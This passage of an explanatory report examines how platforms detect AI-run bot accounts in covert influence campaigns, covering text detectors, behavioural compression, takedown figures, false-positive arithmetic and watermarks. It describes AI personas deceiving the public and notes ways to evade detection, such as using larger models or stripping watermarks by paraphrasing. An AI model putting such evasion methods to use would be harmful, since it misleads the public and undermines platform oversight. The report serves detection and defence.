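Platforms could instead look for text that a model wrote. This works poorly on a single post but much better on a whole account. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, had models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users, then trained detectors to tell the imitations from the originals. The best AUC was 0.97 on posts from that collection but only 0.72 on posts by real AI-run accounts on Twitter, where existing detectors scored between 0.54 and 0.62.

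When Trokhymovych and colleagues averaged the scores of all an account's posts, the best result on the real accounts rose to 0.99. Averaging twenty posts was enough to reach about 0.97. A tendency too small to notice in one post becomes clear over twenty.

But those accounts were unusually easy to catch. They belonged to a network of more than a thousand bots that promoted cryptocurrency scams in 2023. Filippo Menczer, a computer scientist whose team discovered the network, says in an article republished by Stuff that its operators had been "a bit sloppy". Some of the bots had posted ChatGPT's refusal messages by mistake. Even so, Botometer, a detector built by Menczer's laboratory, couldn't distinguish the bots from people. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that a detector that does well on these accounts may struggle with more advanced ones, and they found that larger models wrote text that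 was harder to detect.

The same caution applies to *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which combines text with behaviour. The system records each account's posts, reposts and replies as a string of letters, then compresses the string, which shrinks more when the behaviour is repetitive. It reached 98.46% and 97.50% accuracy on two collections, but one contains the same cryptocurrency bots and the other came from a simulation. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that such tests often overstate detectors' accuracy because they compare bots with randomly chosen users. Comparing bots with real people who post just as often would be a harder and more useful test.

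Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not be enough to identify astroturfing. It would flag the 5,000 residents who have personal agents write to the council, though they are real people with real opinions, and miss the 200 paid students who write their own comments.

### What platforms have removed

In August 2026, X said it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts. About 200 of them had been posting about American data centres and electricity bills, a debate that X acknowledged was legitimate. According to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*, X did not say how many people the posts reached and gave no details about the operators, their ties to China or what the other accounts were doing.

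Outsiders can't tell whether X stopped a major campaign or removed mostly idle accounts. Two Six Technologies had counted only 5,000 to 11,000 active Chinese accounts on the platform, so it's more likely that most were idle. Removing idle accounts is still worthwhile because the owner has to replace them.

According to Meta's *Security* page, the company tries to remove all of a network's accounts and pages together because a network that loses only a few can rebuild around the rest. Novruz (2026) reports in *Meta removes Iran-linked network targeting Azerbaijan in latest threat report* that one recent Iranian network targeting Azerbaijan had 367 Facebook accounts, three pages and 360 Instagram accounts. Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) lists two YouTube campaigns about Colombia's presidential election. Google linked 13 channels to Argentina and 110 to Chile.

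TikTok shut down three covert networks before the Philippine midterm elections of May 2025, according to the South China Morning Post's *TikTok shuts down ‘covert influence networks’ targeting Philippines midterm elections*. TikTok also removed more than a million fake or spam accounts, but most fake accounts have nothing to do with politics, so the three networks are the better measure of what it did about influence operations.

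Totals like these show that a platform is working on the problem, but not how much it misses. Tests in which researchers buy fake engagement are more informative, because they know how many fakes to expect. When NATO StratCom COE bought comments for advertisements, Instagram had the worst result, with more than three times as many fake comments as expected after 72 hours. X let through about a quarter of the expected number, YouTube about a fifth, and TikTok none. TikTok was also the only company that responded to the findings. But a platform that blocks bought comments may still miss AI agents that hold conversations.

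### Why most flagged accounts can be innocent

Suppose a platform has 100 million accounts and 0.1% of them, or 100,000, belong to covert campaigns. Its detector catches 90% of the campaign accounts and wrongly flags only 0.5% of the others. That sounds very accurate, but the detector will flag:

- 100,000 × 90% = 90,000 campaign accounts
- 99,900,000 × 0.5% = 499,500 ordinary accounts

Only about 15% of the flagged accounts belong to campaigns. If the platform banned all of them, it would remove more than five real people for every fake account. For at least half the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 0.09% of ordinary accounts. Published detectors wrongly flag a much larger share. If a system as accurate as TRACE-Bot wrongly flagged 1.5% of ordinary users, that would be about 1.5 million people on this platform.

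Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) shows a similar pattern for content removals in general. It estimates that about one in ten removals was a mistake, even though mistakes affected fewer than one in 1,000 of all items posted. The takedown announcements from X, Meta and TikTok don't give an equivalent figure for coordinated accounts, so nobody outside these companies knows how many real people's accounts they remove along with the fake ones.

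#### Evidence from the whole cluster

The platform can do much better by requiring a second, independent kind of evidence. Suppose it keeps only flagged accounts that also belong to a cluster with the same sign-up pattern or shared devices. If that is true of 80% of the flagged campaign accounts and 1% of the wrongly flagged ones, the numbers become:

| | Campaign accounts | Ordinary accounts | Share of flags that are right |
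|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the first detector | 90,000 | 499,500 | 15% |
| Also in a suspicious cluster | 72,000 | 4,995 | 94% |

The platform misses another 18,000 campaign accounts but spares almost 495,000 real users. Clusters also make human review practical. At five minutes each, checking all 589,500 flagged accounts would take about 49,000 hours, or more than 25 people working for a year. If the remaining 77,000 accounts form clusters of about 100, reviewers have 770 cases, which two people could finish within a year even at four hours a case.

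A mistake about a cluster is worse than a mistake about a single account because it silences 100 real people at once, who probably agree with each other. The calculation also assumes that the two kinds of evidence fail independently. They often won't, because the real users whose posts look most alike may also have joined on the same day for the same reason.

### Fans, activists and people who were persuaded

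The housing charity's 500 supporters would probably form the most suspicious cluster in the city. They post the same paragraph about the cap within hours of receiving an email, and many share a link that hardly anyone else has shared. A similarity network can't distinguish them from sock puppets because both groups are coordinated. Pop fans who organise to get a song into the charts look much the same, and so can strangers who join a viral trend. Silva and colleagues' method adjusts for busy accounts and popular items but not for shared interests.

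A human reviewer can usually tell whether the accounts are genuine. The charity's supporters will have joined the platform over many years, used different phones and posted about children, football and potholes. The appeal may be on the charity's website. If the reviewer is still unsure, the platform can ask the account holders to pass an identity check, or it can temporarily leave the accounts out of its trending lists. Either does less harm than a ban. Trokhymovych and colleagues say that nobody should use their detector for automatic bans, and Pacheco and colleagues recommend inspecting every suspicious cluster by hand.

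Reviewers can't look at every cluster at once, so it also helps to know which ones matter. Di Marco and colleagues found that coordinated accounts had little influence on how posts spread during the 2019 UK election. In several state-backed campaigns, however, the coordinated accounts were at least as well placed to spread material as the most central users.

#### Errors that fall on one side

False alarms can be politically uneven even if nobody intends it. Antonakaki and Ioannidis set their meaning-based detector to catch 80% of the channels in a quiet campaign. It then wrongly flagged about 17% of real channels overall, but the rate varied widely:

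| Type of channel | Share wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Alternative geopolitics | 30% |
| Aggregators of open-source intelligence | 29% |
| Aligned with Iran | 27% |
| Pro-Russian | 16% |
| Palestinian or Arab | 2% |
| Israeli | 0% |

A different detector, which compared words instead of meaning, flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%) during the war between Iran and Israel. With so few channels, the percentages are rough, but the reversal shows that which side gets accused can depend on the choice of method. Channels that repeat the same sources were most at risk of being flagged. A platform that wants to catch quiet campaigns should therefore measure its errors separately for each political community before it acts on the results.

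Detectors can also raise false alarms about people whom a campaign has persuaded. In part of their study, Antonakaki and Ioannidis let campaign channels post inside a simulated Telegram, where AI agents played the ordinary channels. Between 10 and 15 of the ordinary channels began repeating the campaign's claims in their own words, and the detector often flagged them as part of the campaign. If the marketing firm persuades a real resident that the cap will ruin the city, she may start to sound like one of its personas. Banning her would punish someone whom the campaign had deceived. To distinguish her from a persona, the platform would need her account's history or evidence of who raised the argument first.

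### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a developer adds to a model's text. In one common design, the model uses a secret key to split the possible next words into two halves at every step, and slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can count the favoured words, which make up about 50% of ordinary text and might make up 70% of watermarked text.

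Watermarks, like text detectors, work much better for checking accounts than for checking single posts. A watermarked comment of 30 words would have about 21 favoured words instead of the expected 15, but roughly 2% of human comments of that length would have at least as many by chance. On a platform with millions of comments a day, that would cause far too many false alarms. Twenty watermarked comments from one account would contain about 420 favoured words out of 600, which would practically never happen by chance.

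Watermarks have two larger problems. Someone who runs an open-weight model can leave the watermark out, or rewrite the text with another model, so the campaigns that *The New York Times* described could have avoided it. A watermark also shows only that an AI tool produced the text, so a comment that a resident translated into English with a chatbot would carry the same mark as posts from the firm's personas. Watermarks would help against careless operators who use a commercial chatbot, and Menczer wants AI companies and platforms to adopt them more widely. But a platform should treat the mark as one signal among several and never as proof that an account is fake.

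### What outsiders can still check

Independent researchers developed most of the methods in this field, but they have lost much of the data they need to improve them. Menczer says that X ended free academic access to its data in 2023, and that the US government has since dismantled programmes to combat foreign influence campaigns and cut funding for research on them. The research community is also small. Menczer's laboratory at Indiana University helped produce the studies by Pacheco, Silva and Trokhymovych and their colleagues, so a large share of the public evidence depends on the data one group can obtain.

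Silva and colleagues tested their method on operations that a platform had identified years before agents could run accounts. Another problem with such data, Antonakaki and Ioannidis note, is that a detector that scores well on past takedowns may only be good at finding what platforms already find.

Simulations can't fully replace the missing data. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis planted campaigns in their simulated Telegram, every detector failed, including the one that had found the same kind of campaign perfectly in real data. The AI agents playing ordinary channels wrote so much alike that their typical similarity score was about 40 times higher than that of real channels, and the campaigns no longer stood out. This is mainly a flaw in the simulation, but real discussions could also become more uniform if most residents eventually let an AI model polish their comments, and detectors that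 depend on meaning would then work less well.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give approved researchers access to some data, but a researcher with access to one platform can't follow a campaign across several. Schroeder and colleagues have proposed an AI Influence Observatory, an independent body that would gather and publish evidence about such campaigns. In an early version of their paper, they suggested that the United Nations back it. The observatory could combine the evidence that developers and platforms now report separately. It could also plant test campaigns in copies of real data, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis did, and publish each platform's miss and false-alarm rates.

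Such a body would hold sensitive records about political speech, so it would need protection from governments that want to label their critics as bots. It would also need platforms to share their records of devices, phone numbers and network addresses. Otherwise, it would have to rely on posts and public profiles, which are the easiest evidence for a campaign to change.
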